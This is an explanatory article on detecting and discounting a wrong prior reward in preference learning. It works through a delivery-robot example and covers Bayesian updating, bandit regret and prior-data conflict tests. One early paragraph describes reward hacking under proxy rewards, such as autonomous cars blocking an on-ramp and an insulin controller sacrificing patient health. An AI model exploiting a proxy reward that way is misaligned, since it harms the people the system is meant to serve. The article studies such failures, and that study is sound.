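# Detecting and discounting a wrong prior reward in preference learning

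## The learning problem and a small worked case

Preference learning is a family of methods for training artificial agents when nobody can write down exactly what the agent should achieve. People compare two examples of behaviour and pick the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to infer a reward function, a rule that scores any behaviour, and the agent then learns to score highly. Roboticists use these methods to teach robots to handle objects and walk. Chatbot developers use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback to make language models more useful.

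A designer usually has some idea of what people want and can give the algorithm a first reward function, called a prior reward, for the human judgements to refine. A roughly correct prior saves a great deal of human effort, but a badly wrong one pulls the agent towards behaviour that people have already rejected. The ordinary way of combining a prior with data has no step that would reveal this disagreement. Statisticians and designers of clinical trials have dealt with the same problem for decades.

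### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat to introduce the field's vocabulary. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are switching the heater on or off. The reward is +1 when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state or, more generally, gives each action a probability. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of its rewards, though many systems give later rewards less weight. Training adjusts the policy to maximize its expected return.

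The thermostat's reward takes one line to write, but a reward for considerate driving is harder to specify, so researchers can learn it from comparisons instead. In the robot experiments in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), each comparison is between two short segments of behaviour. Other researchers ask for judgements of whole trajectories because they worry that the standard model of human choice fits short clips badly.

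That standard model is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two behaviours, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The log-odds of preferring A equal R(A) − R(B), where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. If the totals are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's total is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. The probabilities depend only on this difference, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every total doesn't change them.

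To fit a reward function, the learner computes for each comparison the probability that the current function gives to the choice the person actually made, and takes minus its logarithm. The average of these numbers is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = average of −log P(the preferred behaviour beats the other)

Suppose the current reward function gives A an 88% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B. Training adjusts the function, usually a neural network, to reduce the average loss, which amounts to finding the function that makes the observed choices most probable.

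### Where prior rewards come from

Cao and colleagues tried three sources of prior reward. The first was a hand-written formula. For a robot arm that has to move an object to a goal, the formula subtracted the distance from hand to object and the distance from object to goal. The second was code that a language model, GPT-5, wrote from a description of the task. The third was a reward inferred to explain 50 demonstrations. Their learner then adds a correction, fitted to comparisons, to whichever prior it has.

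The main reason to use a prior reward is to reduce the number of comparisons needed. Training on simulated arm tasks usually uses 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 comparisons in all. When Cao and colleagues cut each round to five comparisons, a standard learner without a prior reward fell below 60% success, while learners with the hand-written or language-model prior stayed at 85% or more. The demonstration-based prior did worse in small rounds because 50 demonstrations leave much of the task uncovered. A scripted teacher with access to the true reward answered the comparisons, so the experiment measures how many comparisons a prior can save but not how people would have answered them.

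These priors were decent guesses. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) study worse ones in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward, in their terms, is one that a designer writes to stand in for what people want. Their examples come from an established set of test problems. A traffic controller rewarded for average speed, as a stand-in for smooth traffic, has its autonomous cars block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge. An insulin controller whose reward prioritises treatment cost sacrifices the patient's health. A pandemic planner whose reward omits the political damage from lockdowns keeps heavy restrictions in place when few people are infected.

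A proxy reward is also a single function, with no indication of how sure its author was. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues remark that people can find it hard to say how sure they are. Yet any method that combines the proxy with comparisons must give it a prior weight, which determines how much the proxy counts relative to the feedback. If nobody chooses that weight, a software default will set it.

### Combining a belief with data

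Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for the combination. Let θ be the unknown quantity. The prior p(θ) describes what the learner believes before seeing data, and the likelihood p(data | θ) is the probability of the data for each possible θ. The posterior, the belief afterwards, is proportional to their product:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

The arithmetic is simple when both ingredients are normal (bell-shaped) curves. Suppose the prior has mean m₀ and variance v₀, and the data give an estimate m with variance v. The reciprocal of a variance is a precision, and precisions add:

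posterior precision = 1/v₀ + 1/v

posterior mean = (m₀/v₀ + m/v) / (1/v₀ + 1/v)

The posterior mean is thus an average of the two estimates, weighted by their precisions. Here the prior weight is the prior's precision, though other methods express it as an exponent or a mixture probability. Cao and colleagues use the same reasoning to motivate their training objective for reward models on real robots. They start from a normal prior centred on the designer's reward, which becomes a penalty on squared departures from that reward, and a narrower prior gives a heavier penalty.

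### A delivery robot

A case with one unknown shows how this average behaves when the prior is wrong. A company is training a robot to carry parcels through an office building, and the robot's designer believes that people prefer the faster of two deliveries. Let θ be the log-odds that a person shown a fast and a slow delivery picks the fast one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, θ is the fast delivery's total reward minus the slow one's. The designer's prior for θ is N(2, 0.5²), a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. At θ = 2, about 88% of people would choose the faster delivery.

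The company then collects 20 comparisons. We look at three possible results, in which 17, 13 or 6 people choose the faster delivery. If k of the 20 choose it, the estimated log-odds are log(k / (20 − k)), with a variance of roughly 1/k + 1/(20 − k). All calculations with the robot treat this estimate as normally distributed, which is an approximation. It fails when everybody agrees, but it is accurate enough here. For six of 20, the posterior peaks at 0.45 with the exact likelihood and at 0.54 with the approximation.

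| People choosing the faster delivery | Log-odds from comparisons alone | Variance | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Share choosing faster at the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 1.90 | 0.39 | 87% |
| 13 of 20 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.34 | 78% |
| 6 of 20 | −0.85 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 63% |

When 17 of 20 people prefer the faster delivery, the prior and the feedback agree, so averaging them does no harm. In the bottom row, 14 of 20 people wanted the slower delivery, but the posterior mean still has the wrong sign, at +0.54, so the robot will keep hurrying. The prior has precision 4 and the comparisons have precision 4.2, so the posterior mean falls about halfway between the prior mean of 2 and the comparisons' estimate of −0.85.

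The posterior's standard deviation is a bigger problem than its mean. It is 0.35, smaller than both the prior's 0.5 and the 0.49 that the comparisons alone would give, so the learner's uncertainty has fallen even though its estimate has the wrong sign. On the comparisons alone, the probability that most people prefer the slower delivery is about 96%. Averaging in the designer's belief lowers it to about 6%.

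The calculation is correct. The formula for posterior precision includes the two variances but not the distance between the estimates, so disagreement cannot widen the result. The learner even ends up slightly more certain when the data contradict the designer (six of 20) than when they support the designer (17 of 20), because a more lopsided split gives a less precise estimate of the log-odds. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, find the same behaviour in the usual model for counts of successes, where the prior acts like a set of imaginary earlier observations. They write that updating averages the conflict away, "giving a false sense of certainty".

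When a prior and data conflict strongly, they can produce a confident answer that neither supports. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, attributes this to the thin tails of the normal curve. In the robot's case, the likelihood is about 25 million times smaller at the designer's favourite value, 2, than at the best-fitting value, −0.85. The prior is about 11 million times smaller at −0.85 than at 2. At 0.54, each curve is between a fiftieth and a seventieth of its peak, so the product of prior and likelihood is far larger there than at either 2 or −0.85.

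### Prior–data conflict

Six of 20 is an example of prior–data conflict. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, use the term for data that would be surprising under the values the prior favours but that other values in the model would explain well. Here the prior predicts about 17, while a θ near −0.85 in the Bradley–Terry model explains the six. Evans and Moshonov distinguish this from a failure of the model itself, where the data would be surprising under every value of θ. The distinction matters in practice because more data will eventually outweigh a wrong prior but will not correct a wrong model.

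Until enough data arrive, the prior influences the estimate most in the cases where it is least trustworthy. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, observe that a prior's influence grows with its conflict with the data, and the table shows the same pattern. The designer's belief moves the estimate by 0.16 when 17 people choose the faster delivery, by 0.65 when 13 do, and by 1.39 when six do.

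How much damage a wrong prior does depends on its width as well as its centre. A vague prior is so wide that it barely affects the estimate. If the designer had kept the guess of 2 but given it a standard deviation of 5, a result of six of 20 would have produced a posterior mean of −0.82, almost what the comparisons give alone. A mildly wrong prior leads to an error only in how strong the preference is. If the true value is near 0.62, as a result of 13 of 20 suggests, the designer has overstated how much people care about speed, but the robot still does roughly what they want. A confidently wrong prior is narrow, with the truth far out in its tail, and can reverse the decision.

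Confidence can do this even when the guess is not far off. Gagnon distinguishes a prior with moderate spread centred far from the truth from one that is centred closer but is much too narrow. A designer who guessed only 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would finish at 0.45 after six of 20, about as badly off as the designer who guessed 2. The distinction matters for repairs because some priors yield to the data when their centre is wrong but not when their spread is too small. Gagnon also assumes that the data and the model can be trusted, so the prior should yield. That assumption needs separate justification when the data are human comparisons.

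### The same problem in medicine

A trial of a new drug compares patients who receive it with a control group who do not. Recruiting controls is slow, and for a rare disease there may be too few patients, so statisticians sometimes add historical controls, patients who had the standard treatment (or none) in earlier trials. The historical controls correspond to the designer's belief, and the new trial's own controls correspond to the 20 comparisons. According to *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, the new trial can be smaller and shorter if the two control groups have similar outcomes. If they do not, the estimated effect of the drug can be biased, with more false positives and less chance of detecting a real benefit. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* attributes such differences to changes in standard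 care or in the kind of patient who enrols, among other causes. The parallel with the robot is close but incomplete, because historical controls are real patients whom a statistician can count, whereas the designer's 0.5 is only a statement of confidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) tells companies to specify the prior in advance, justify it in the trial's protocol and address how far it influences the results.

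## How strongly a prior reward resists contrary feedback

The delivery robot still hurried after 20 comparisons, although 14 of the 20 people preferred the slower delivery. Collecting more comparisons may not help. How a prior is built into a learner determines whether its influence fades as feedback accumulates or persists however much feedback arrives.

### Priors that feedback can and cannot overrule

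Many learners score a behaviour with a weighted sum of its features, such as speed, noise and distance from people, and put a normal prior on the weights. The log posterior is the sum of a prior term, one term for each comparison, and a constant. The prior term doesn't grow as comparisons are added, so enough relevant comparisons will outweigh it. If 30% of people keep choosing the faster delivery, as six of 20 did, the robot's posterior mean crosses zero after about 45 comparisons. With the exact likelihood, the posterior's peak crosses zero when the people choosing the slower delivery outnumber the others by 16, which takes 40 comparisons at that split.

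A penalty on squared departures from the designer's function, which Cao and colleagues derive from a normal prior, should behave in the same way. It does if the learner adds the penalty to the sum of the comparison losses. But training programs often minimise the average loss:

average loss + (c/2)(θ − m₀)²

Multiplying this objective by the number of comparisons, n, doesn't move its minimum. The first part becomes the summed loss and the second becomes (nc/2)(θ − m₀)², which corresponds to a normal prior with precision nc. So if c is fixed, the prior strengthens as fast as evidence accumulates. In the robot's case, c = 0.2 matches the designer's precision of 4 at 20 comparisons, and the estimate would still be +0.54 after 20,000. For the penalty to fade, the programmer has to divide c by n.

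In a fixed weighted sum, a prior reward also keeps the same weight however much feedback contradicts it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) studies a simulated household robot that infers what its owner, Alice, cares about from the state in which she left a room. If she could easily have broken a vase but didn't, she probably wanted it intact. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus λ times a reward that Alice specified, where λ is a constant that the researchers tuned. This works well when the two rewards concern different things. In one test, the specified reward covers only reaching a purple door and the inferred reward penalises broken vases, so the robot walks round the vase.

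When both rewards concern the same thing, more evidence cannot reduce the specified reward's contribution. For the delivery robot, the sum would be −0.85 + 2λ, so any λ above 0.42 keeps it hurrying, however many people have answered. Shah and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that the robot could perhaps tell Alice about a conflict and ask her for more information. Cao and colleagues fit their correction to the comparisons, so it can cancel the prior.

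Pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is a less visible prior, because a reward model built from a language model starts with that model's leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama initially favoured words about agency (roughly, achievement and control), while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion (warmth and connection). These leanings faded as the researchers trained on more human preferences, and the source of the preferences made little difference. But in another team's reward models, a marked gap between the two families remained after more than 630,000 preferences. This may be because that team had kept part of the original language model and added a training term to preserve its ability to generate text.

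The experiment covers only two dimensions of value and two base models, so it cannot show how long other leanings last. Developers also cannot calculate the strength of pre-training from a formula, because it enters as a starting point and not as a term in the loss. They have to measure it by training on increasing amounts of feedback and checking what remains.

A designer can also turn the prior into data by using the prior reward to label pairs of behaviours and mixing these synthetic comparisons with the human ones. If the designer adds 20 synthetic comparisons, and the faster delivery wins 88% of them as θ = 2 implies, their influence fades as human comparisons accumulate, much as the normal prior's does. But if the training program draws half of every batch from the synthetic set, the prior keeps half of the weight however many human comparisons are added. If the behaviour with the higher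 prior reward is always labelled the winner, the faster delivery wins all 20 comparisons, which overstates the designer's confidence.

A prior resists contrary feedback most strongly when it gives the true reward a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no feedback can raise that probability. For example, a designer who is certain that nobody likes slow deliveries might allow only positive values of θ. If people's comparisons keep favouring slow deliveries, the estimate of θ falls towards zero, and the learner wrongly concludes that people hardly care about speed. Similarly, if a language model proposes five candidate reward functions and all of them are wrong, the posterior concentrates on the one that fits the feedback least badly. Taking a proxy reward literally is the extreme case, because it puts all the probability on one function.

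The following table traces the robot's estimate of θ when 30% of people choose the faster delivery throughout. The comparisons alone would give −0.85.

| How the prior enters | After 20 comparisons | After 200 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior (mean 2, standard deviation 0.5) | 0.54 | −0.60 | −0.82 |
| 20 synthetic comparisons | 0.37 | −0.61 | −0.82 |
| Average loss plus a penalty with c = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
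| Synthetic comparisons as half of every batch | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Fixed weighted sum with λ = 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Normal prior cut off below zero | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

A learner can eventually recover from a wrong prior if that prior gives the truth any positive probability, however small. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, call this the "grain of truth" condition and point out that it guarantees little over short periods. Their example is a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves. Similarly, a company that can afford only 50 comparisons needs to know how many of them it will take to outweigh a wrong prior.

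### What a prior is worth in comparisons

Precision converts directly into comparisons. When a share s of people choose the faster delivery, each comparison adds s(1 − s) to the precision of the estimated log-odds. At 30% that is 0.21, equivalent to a variance of about 4.8 for a single comparison. The designer's prior has precision 4, and 4 / 0.21 is about 19, so its effective sample size is 19 comparisons. In symbols, with σ² for the variance of one comparison and τ² for the variance of the prior,

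effective sample size = σ² / τ²

The prior's share of the posterior mean after n comparisons is then 19 / (19 + n). It is 49% after 20 comparisons, 16% after 100 and 2% after 1,000.

The figure of 19 depends on how people's choices actually split. An even split gives the most information, 0.25 per comparison, and the same prior is then worth 16 comparisons. If 88% choose the faster delivery, as the designer expects, each comparison adds only 0.105 and the prior is worth 38. Quoting a single effective sample size for a prior therefore means assuming a particular true preference.

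Even so, the conversion is a useful check on a standard deviation chosen without much thought. At the 30% split, a standard deviation of 0.1 is equivalent to 476 comparisons, and one of 5 to about a fifth of a comparison. A designer who chose 0.1 might hesitate to claim the equivalent of 476 human judgements. The calculation measures only confidence, though, so a wildly wrong prior can have the same effective sample size as an accurate one.

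### When an informative prior beats a flat one

A flat prior is the limit of a vague prior as its width grows without end, and it leaves the comparisons' estimate unchanged. Whether an informative prior does better depends on its error, δ, the distance between its mean and the truth. After n comparisons the posterior mean gives the prior a share w = σ² / (σ² + nτ²). The expected squared error of the posterior mean has a part that comes from the prior being wrong and a part that comes from noise in the comparisons:

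w²δ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

With a flat prior w is zero, and the error is σ²/n. The informative prior is at least as good when

w²δ² ≤ (σ²/n) × w(2 − w)

Dividing by w² and substituting for w gives the condition

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) states this crossover as a reference point for an audit of language models' guesses. If δ² is at most 2τ², the left side is never positive, so the prior helps at every n. A prior can therefore be off by up to about 1.41 of its own standard deviations and still do no harm on average. A prior that is off by more helps only up to n = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²).

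For the robot, τ² is 0.25 and σ² is about 4.8. A prior with an error of 0.7 or less helps for any number of comparisons. A prior with an error of 1.0 helps for about nine comparisons and hurts afterwards. If the truth is −0.85, the designer's error is 2.85, and the prior hurts from the first comparison.

A wrong prior can increase the error by more than a correct one reduces it. After 20 comparisons, a flat prior gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.49. A prior as strong as the designer's would reduce that to 0.25 if its mean were exactly right. If the mean is off by 1.0, the typical error is 0.55, slightly worse than with the flat prior, and if it is off by 2.85, the typical error is 1.41. The designer who guesses 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 is off by only 1.35, but that prior is so narrow that it helps for only two comparisons. After 20, its typical error is 1.30.

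These thresholds come from the normal model, which is least accurate for very small samples. After one comparison, the Bradley–Terry estimate under a flat prior is infinite, because the model fits a single choice best when it gives that choice a probability of 1. Any sensible prior gives a better estimate, so "from the first comparison" overstates the case against the prior if taken literally. A more serious limitation is that the condition depends on δ, which nobody knows in advance. It also takes τ² as given, although a language model asked for a range often gives one that is far too narrow.

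With several reward weights, the crossover applies to each weight separately if the features vary independently in the comparisons. Zou and Liu also give the general formula for the bias, which shows that a prior's error shrinks only in the directions that the data cover. For example, if both deliveries in every pair follow the same route, no number of comparisons will correct a wrong weight on route choice.

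### When the learner chooses what to try

The learner's beliefs often determine which behavior people get to judge, whereas in the cases so far, feedback did not depend on those beliefs. For example, a robot trained on a reward for speed makes fast deliveries. If people compare only its recent deliveries, they can't express a preference for a slow one. When the prior reward is wrong, people therefore provide less evidence against it.

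Researchers study this problem in bandits, a simplified setting in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a reward for that action only. A common strategy is Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one model of the world at random from its posterior at each step and takes the action that is best under that model. It therefore takes each action with the probability it currently assigns to that action being best. Regret is the expected total reward the learner loses by not always taking the best action.

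Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, work out the regret for two actions and two candidate models. Let T be the number of steps and p the prior probability of the true model. They prove that

- with a poor prior (small p), regret is at most of order √(T/p);
- with a good prior (p near 1), regret is at most of order √((1 − p)T).

The proofs assume that one observation cannot change the relative odds of the models by more than a fixed factor. Ignoring constants, lowering p from 50% to 1% multiplies the first bound by about seven. Raising p from 90% to 99% divides the second bound by about three.

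Liu and Li also construct problems in which the regret is this large. For the poor prior, action A succeeds with probability ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the false one, while action B succeeds half the time under both. Only trying A provides evidence about which model is right, and a learner that trusts the false model avoids A. They set Δ = 1/√(8pT). With T = 10,000 and p = 1%, Δ is about 0.035, so the learner has to distinguish success rates of 53.5% and 46.5%. If its belief in the true model stays near 1%, it will try A only about 100 times, too few to overturn odds of 99 to 1. Choosing B throughout would yield TΔ = √(T/p)/√8 fewer successes than choosing A, or about 354.

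In the good-prior problem, the safe action is instead the best one, and the remaining doubt, 1 − p, leads the learner to waste some steps on the other action. This waste is small, so a confident and correct prior is worth having.

The upper bounds rely on a property of Bayes' rule. If p is the learner's current probability for the true model, the expected value of 1/p after the next observation equals its present value. If a learner starts at p = 1%, then 1/p starts at 100 and must still average 100 across runs at any later step. Suppose that by some step the learner has become almost certain of the true model in nine runs out of ten, so 1/p is near 1 in those runs. In the other runs, 1/p must then average about 990, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.1%. So even when the learner recovers in most runs, in a few it loses further confidence in the true model, and under Thompson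 sampling it then tries the informative action less often.

Replacing Thompson sampling with another standard method does not necessarily remove this sensitivity. Liu and Li compare Thompson sampling with EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that can start from the same prior weights, and find that both have the same worst-case dependence on p, apart from logarithmic factors.

Simchowitz and colleagues derive a different bound, for priors that are only slightly wrong. Their learner faces a series of problems drawn from a true prior, such as many new readers of a news site, and runs Thompson sampling with another prior. Compared with the same algorithm using the correct prior, the expected loss of reward on each problem is at most

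2H² × TV × B

Here H is the number of decisions per problem and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors assign to the same event.

One factor of H arises because each decision gives the two learners another chance to diverge, so the probability that they ever do is at most 2H × TV. The other arises because a learner that has diverged can lose up to B at every step. With TV = 0.01, B = 1 and ten decisions, the bound is 2, out of a maximum possible loss of 10. At 50 decisions, the bound equals the maximum possible loss of 50 and is no longer informative. Simchowitz and colleagues show that some pairs of priors come within about a factor of four of the bound when there are many actions. A variant that draws k models at each step and follows the most optimistic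 can be k times as sensitive.

The bound is reassuring when an estimated prior is slightly off, but not for the prior of the robot's designer. If preferences across many offices followed a normal distribution with mean −0.85 and standard deviation 0.5, the total variation distance between that distribution and the designer's prior would be above 0.99.

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the loss per step never shrinks. A safe action succeeds half the time, and a risky action is equally likely to have a success rate of 75% or 25%. The learner's prior, however, gives the 75% rate a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of steps. Thompson sampling tries the risky action only when it draws the 75% rate. With T = 1,000, the chance of this is one in a million at each step and about one in a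 thousand over all the steps. So in the half of cases where the risky action is better, the learner almost certainly never tries it and loses an average of 0.25 successes per step. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the example makes the prior more extreme as T grows.

This appears to contradict standard theorems under which Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero. Cai and colleagues explain that the theorems fix the problem and the prior and let T grow, so the learner eventually tries everything, whereas the example lets the prior probability of the truth fall as T rises. Someone with a fixed budget of T trials therefore needs to compare the prior with that budget. Under Thompson sampling with a correct model, an action whose prior probability of being best is below 1/T gets less than one trial on average. Screening out unlikely actions is also the main benefit of a good prior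 when there are many candidates, but a wrong prior screens out the best action just as effectively.

### An inverted prior at three strengths

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, tested a prior that ranks the options backwards. ParetoBandit is software that sends each user's prompt to one of several language models and learns from a quality score for the answer, without seeing scores for the other models. Its prior comes from earlier scores, which the operator scales to count as a chosen number of observations. To invert the prior, Taberner-Miller swapped the earlier scores of Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of three models, and Llama-3.1-8B, the worst. Their true average scores on the test prompts were 0.932 and 0.793.

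Each condition had 20 runs over 1,824 prompts, with no limit on spending. Regret is the total shortfall from the best available answer to each prompt. With no prior, median regret was 78.2.

| Prior | Median regret at effective sample size 10 | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to representative prompts | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Inverted | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

At an effective sample size of 1,000, the inverted prior raised median regret by 37%, and the learner without a prior did better in 17 of the 20 runs. At an effective sample size of 10, the inverted prior left median regret unchanged. A correct prior of that strength still cut regret by 17%, more than half of the 29% reduction from the strongest correct prior.

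Two priors with less drastic errors still did better than no prior at every strength. One, fitted only to general-knowledge questions, was wrong about the size of the differences between the models but ranked them correctly. The other, fitted only to mathematics problems, barely distinguished the three models, which all score well on those problems.

The experimental set-up affects how far these results carry over. ParetoBandit gradually forgets, multiplying the weight of old evidence by 0.997 with each request. By Taberner-Miller's formula, new evidence matches a prior worth 1,000 observations after about 460 requests, so a wrong prior would probably affect a learner that never forgets for longer. The learner without a prior also used a higher exploration rate, 0.05 against 0.01, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior. The feedback was also unusually clean because another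 language model gave each answer a fixed score, whereas two people comparing the same pair of deliveries may disagree.

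## Statistical tests for conflict between a prior and the data

An inverted prior does less harm if somebody notices it early. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal that a prior is wrong, so statisticians have developed separate checks that compare the data a prior predicts with the observed data. Such a check takes one line of arithmetic for the delivery robot, but is harder to carry out and interpret for a reward function with many parameters.

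### Predicting the feedback from the prior

The statistician George Box proposed the basic method in 1980. A prior and a model of the data together imply which data sets are likely. If the real data look nothing like these, then the prior, the model or both are in doubt. The robot's designer could carry out the check as follows:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior, N(2, 0.5²).
2. Simulate 20 people's choices at that θ with the Bradley–Terry model.
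3. Summarise the simulated choices in one number, such as how many people chose the faster delivery.
4. Repeat this many times. The spread of the results is the prior predictive distribution.
5. Find the share of simulated results at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the prior predictive p-value.

About 62% of the simulated counts are 17, 18 or 19. A count of six or fewer turns up about three times in 100,000.

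If everything is normal, nobody needs to simulate. The estimate from the comparisons is θ plus noise, so its predicted variance is the sum of the prior's variance v₀ and the noise variance v. The check measures the distance between the estimate m and the prior mean m₀ on that scale:

z = |m − m₀| / √(v₀ + v)

p = 2(1 − Φ(z))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

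| People choosing the faster delivery | z | p (normal approximation) | p (exact distribution of the count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 13 of 20 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.035 |
| 6 of 20 | 4.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 |

The posterior's standard deviation was almost the same for counts of 13 and 6 out of 20, but the p-values differed by a factor of about 1,000. Careless raters could also produce a surprising count, so a small p-value does not prove that the designer was wrong.

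### Choosing a summary that tests the prior

The choice of summary in step 3 matters because some summaries can be surprising for reasons unrelated to the designer's belief. Suppose the company recorded the longest run of identical answers, and the first six people chose the faster delivery while the next 14 chose the slower one. A run of 14 would be surprising at most values of θ, and would suggest that the answers influenced one another or that something changed partway through.

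Evans and Moshonov therefore restrict Box's check to a minimal sufficient statistic, the most compact summary that keeps all the information about θ, which for the robot is the count. They prove that once the count is known, the distribution of the remaining details, such as the order of the answers, does not depend on the prior, so those details can test the model but not the prior. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) sets out the resulting procedure of checking the model first, and the prior only if the data do not contradict the model.

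Evans and Moshonov also define "extreme" by probability and not by distance from the centre. If m(t) is the prior predictive probability (or density) of a result t, then

p = P(m(T) ≤ m(t observed))

where T is a result simulated from the prior. In one of their examples, a prior puts a success rate at around 20%, with most of its mass below 50%. Nine successes in ten trials give p = 0.0001, whereas one success in ten gives p = 0.74.

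Using the whole data set instead of a sufficient statistic can make the check useless. *A limit result for the prior predictive* (Evans and Jang, 2011) gives an example with normally distributed measurements. As the sample grows, the random scatter of the measurements hides any effect of the prior, and the distribution of Box's p-value approaches uniform between 0 and 1, however wrong the prior is.

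With a sufficient statistic, the p-value converges to something useful. In the normal case its limit is

2(1 − Φ(|true θ − m₀| / √v₀))

As more people answer, the p-value comes to reflect how far the true θ lies in the prior's tails. If the true θ is −0.85, it is 5.7 prior standard deviations from the designer's guess, and p falls towards about one in 80 million. If the true θ is 1.5, it is one standard deviation away, and p settles near 0.32. So a prior can pass the test without being centred on the truth, as long as the truth is a plausible draw from it.

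A vague prior passes almost any test. With a standard deviation of 5, the designer's guess of 2 gives p = 0.57 after six of 20. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (Abdelrazeq, Al-Labadi and Alzaatreh, 2019) advises against widening a prior until the conflict disappears, because this introduces bias into the analysis.

The p-value also does not measure how much damage the prior does. The designer who guessed 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 ended up about as badly off as the one who guessed 2, but the p-value for the narrower prior is 0.007, about 150 times larger.

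### Other measures of disagreement

A statistician can measure how far the data moved the learner's beliefs, instead of locating the data within the prior's predictions. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2016) uses a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the posterior average of the log ratio of posterior to prior density. For the robot, this divergence is 0.07 after 17 of 20, 1.19 after 13 and 4.36 after six.

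Informative data always change beliefs, so these numbers need a baseline for comparison. Nott and colleagues simulate data sets from the prior and compute the share whose divergence is at least as large as that of the observed data. This share is the p-value. In the normal case with a fixed noise variance, the divergence depends on the data only through the distance from m₀, so the p-value is the same as before.

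With a continuous statistic, the p-value of Evans and Moshonov can change if the statistician rescales the statistic non-linearly, for instance from log-odds to percentages. A divergence between prior and posterior does not have this problem. But it requires a new posterior for every simulated data set, which is slow for complicated models, so Nott and colleagues suggest fast approximations. A single overall divergence also does not show which part of the prior is wrong.

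For that purpose, the later paper by Nott and colleagues on prior expansions places the prior in a larger family indexed by a number γ. The check statistic is a score, the rate at which the log-probability of the data changes as γ moves away from its original value:

S = d/dγ log p(data | γ)

Suppose γ is the logarithm of the prior's variance, so that raising γ widens the prior. The robot's score is then −0.17 after 17 of 20, which means that widening the prior would make the data slightly less probable. The score is 0.81 after 13 and 4.00 after six, and in the last case widening the prior would make the data much more probable. If γ shifts the prior's mean instead, the score's sign shows which way the designer erred.

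The score can be computed from the posterior alone, without identifying a sufficient statistic. However, it responds only to the kinds of fault that the chosen family represents. Nott and colleagues warn that γ is a device for testing and that any replacement prior needs its own check.

Larger models often combine several sources of evidence, and a conflict may affect only one part of the model. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) describes a test that splits such a model at one unknown quantity. The test makes two copies of that quantity, estimates each from a different part of the evidence, and examines the difference δ between them. The conflict p-value is twice the smaller of P(δ ≤ 0) and P(δ > 0).

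For the robot, one copy follows the designer's prior and the other follows the comparisons alone. Their difference has mean 2.85 and variance 0.49, which again gives p = 0.00005. Splitting is more useful in a model of many offices, where it could compare one office's preferences with a prediction from the other offices. Presanis and colleagues use splitting to look for inconsistent sources in estimates of HIV prevalence and influenza severity.

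Splitting is limited because the copy informed by the data needs its own starting prior, normally a flat one. If all 20 people choose the faster delivery, a flat prior on the log-odds gives that copy an improper distribution. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025) add in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* that splitting can locate a conflict but reveals little about its nature. They combine splitting with scores from prior expansions so that a statistician can look for a particular fault at a particular place in the model.

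The test for whether a score is surprising relies on a property of Bayesian models. If θ comes from the prior and the data come from θ, then a single draw from the posterior follows the prior distribution, averaged over all possible data sets. A draw that is very unlikely under the prior therefore indicates a fault in the prior or the model.

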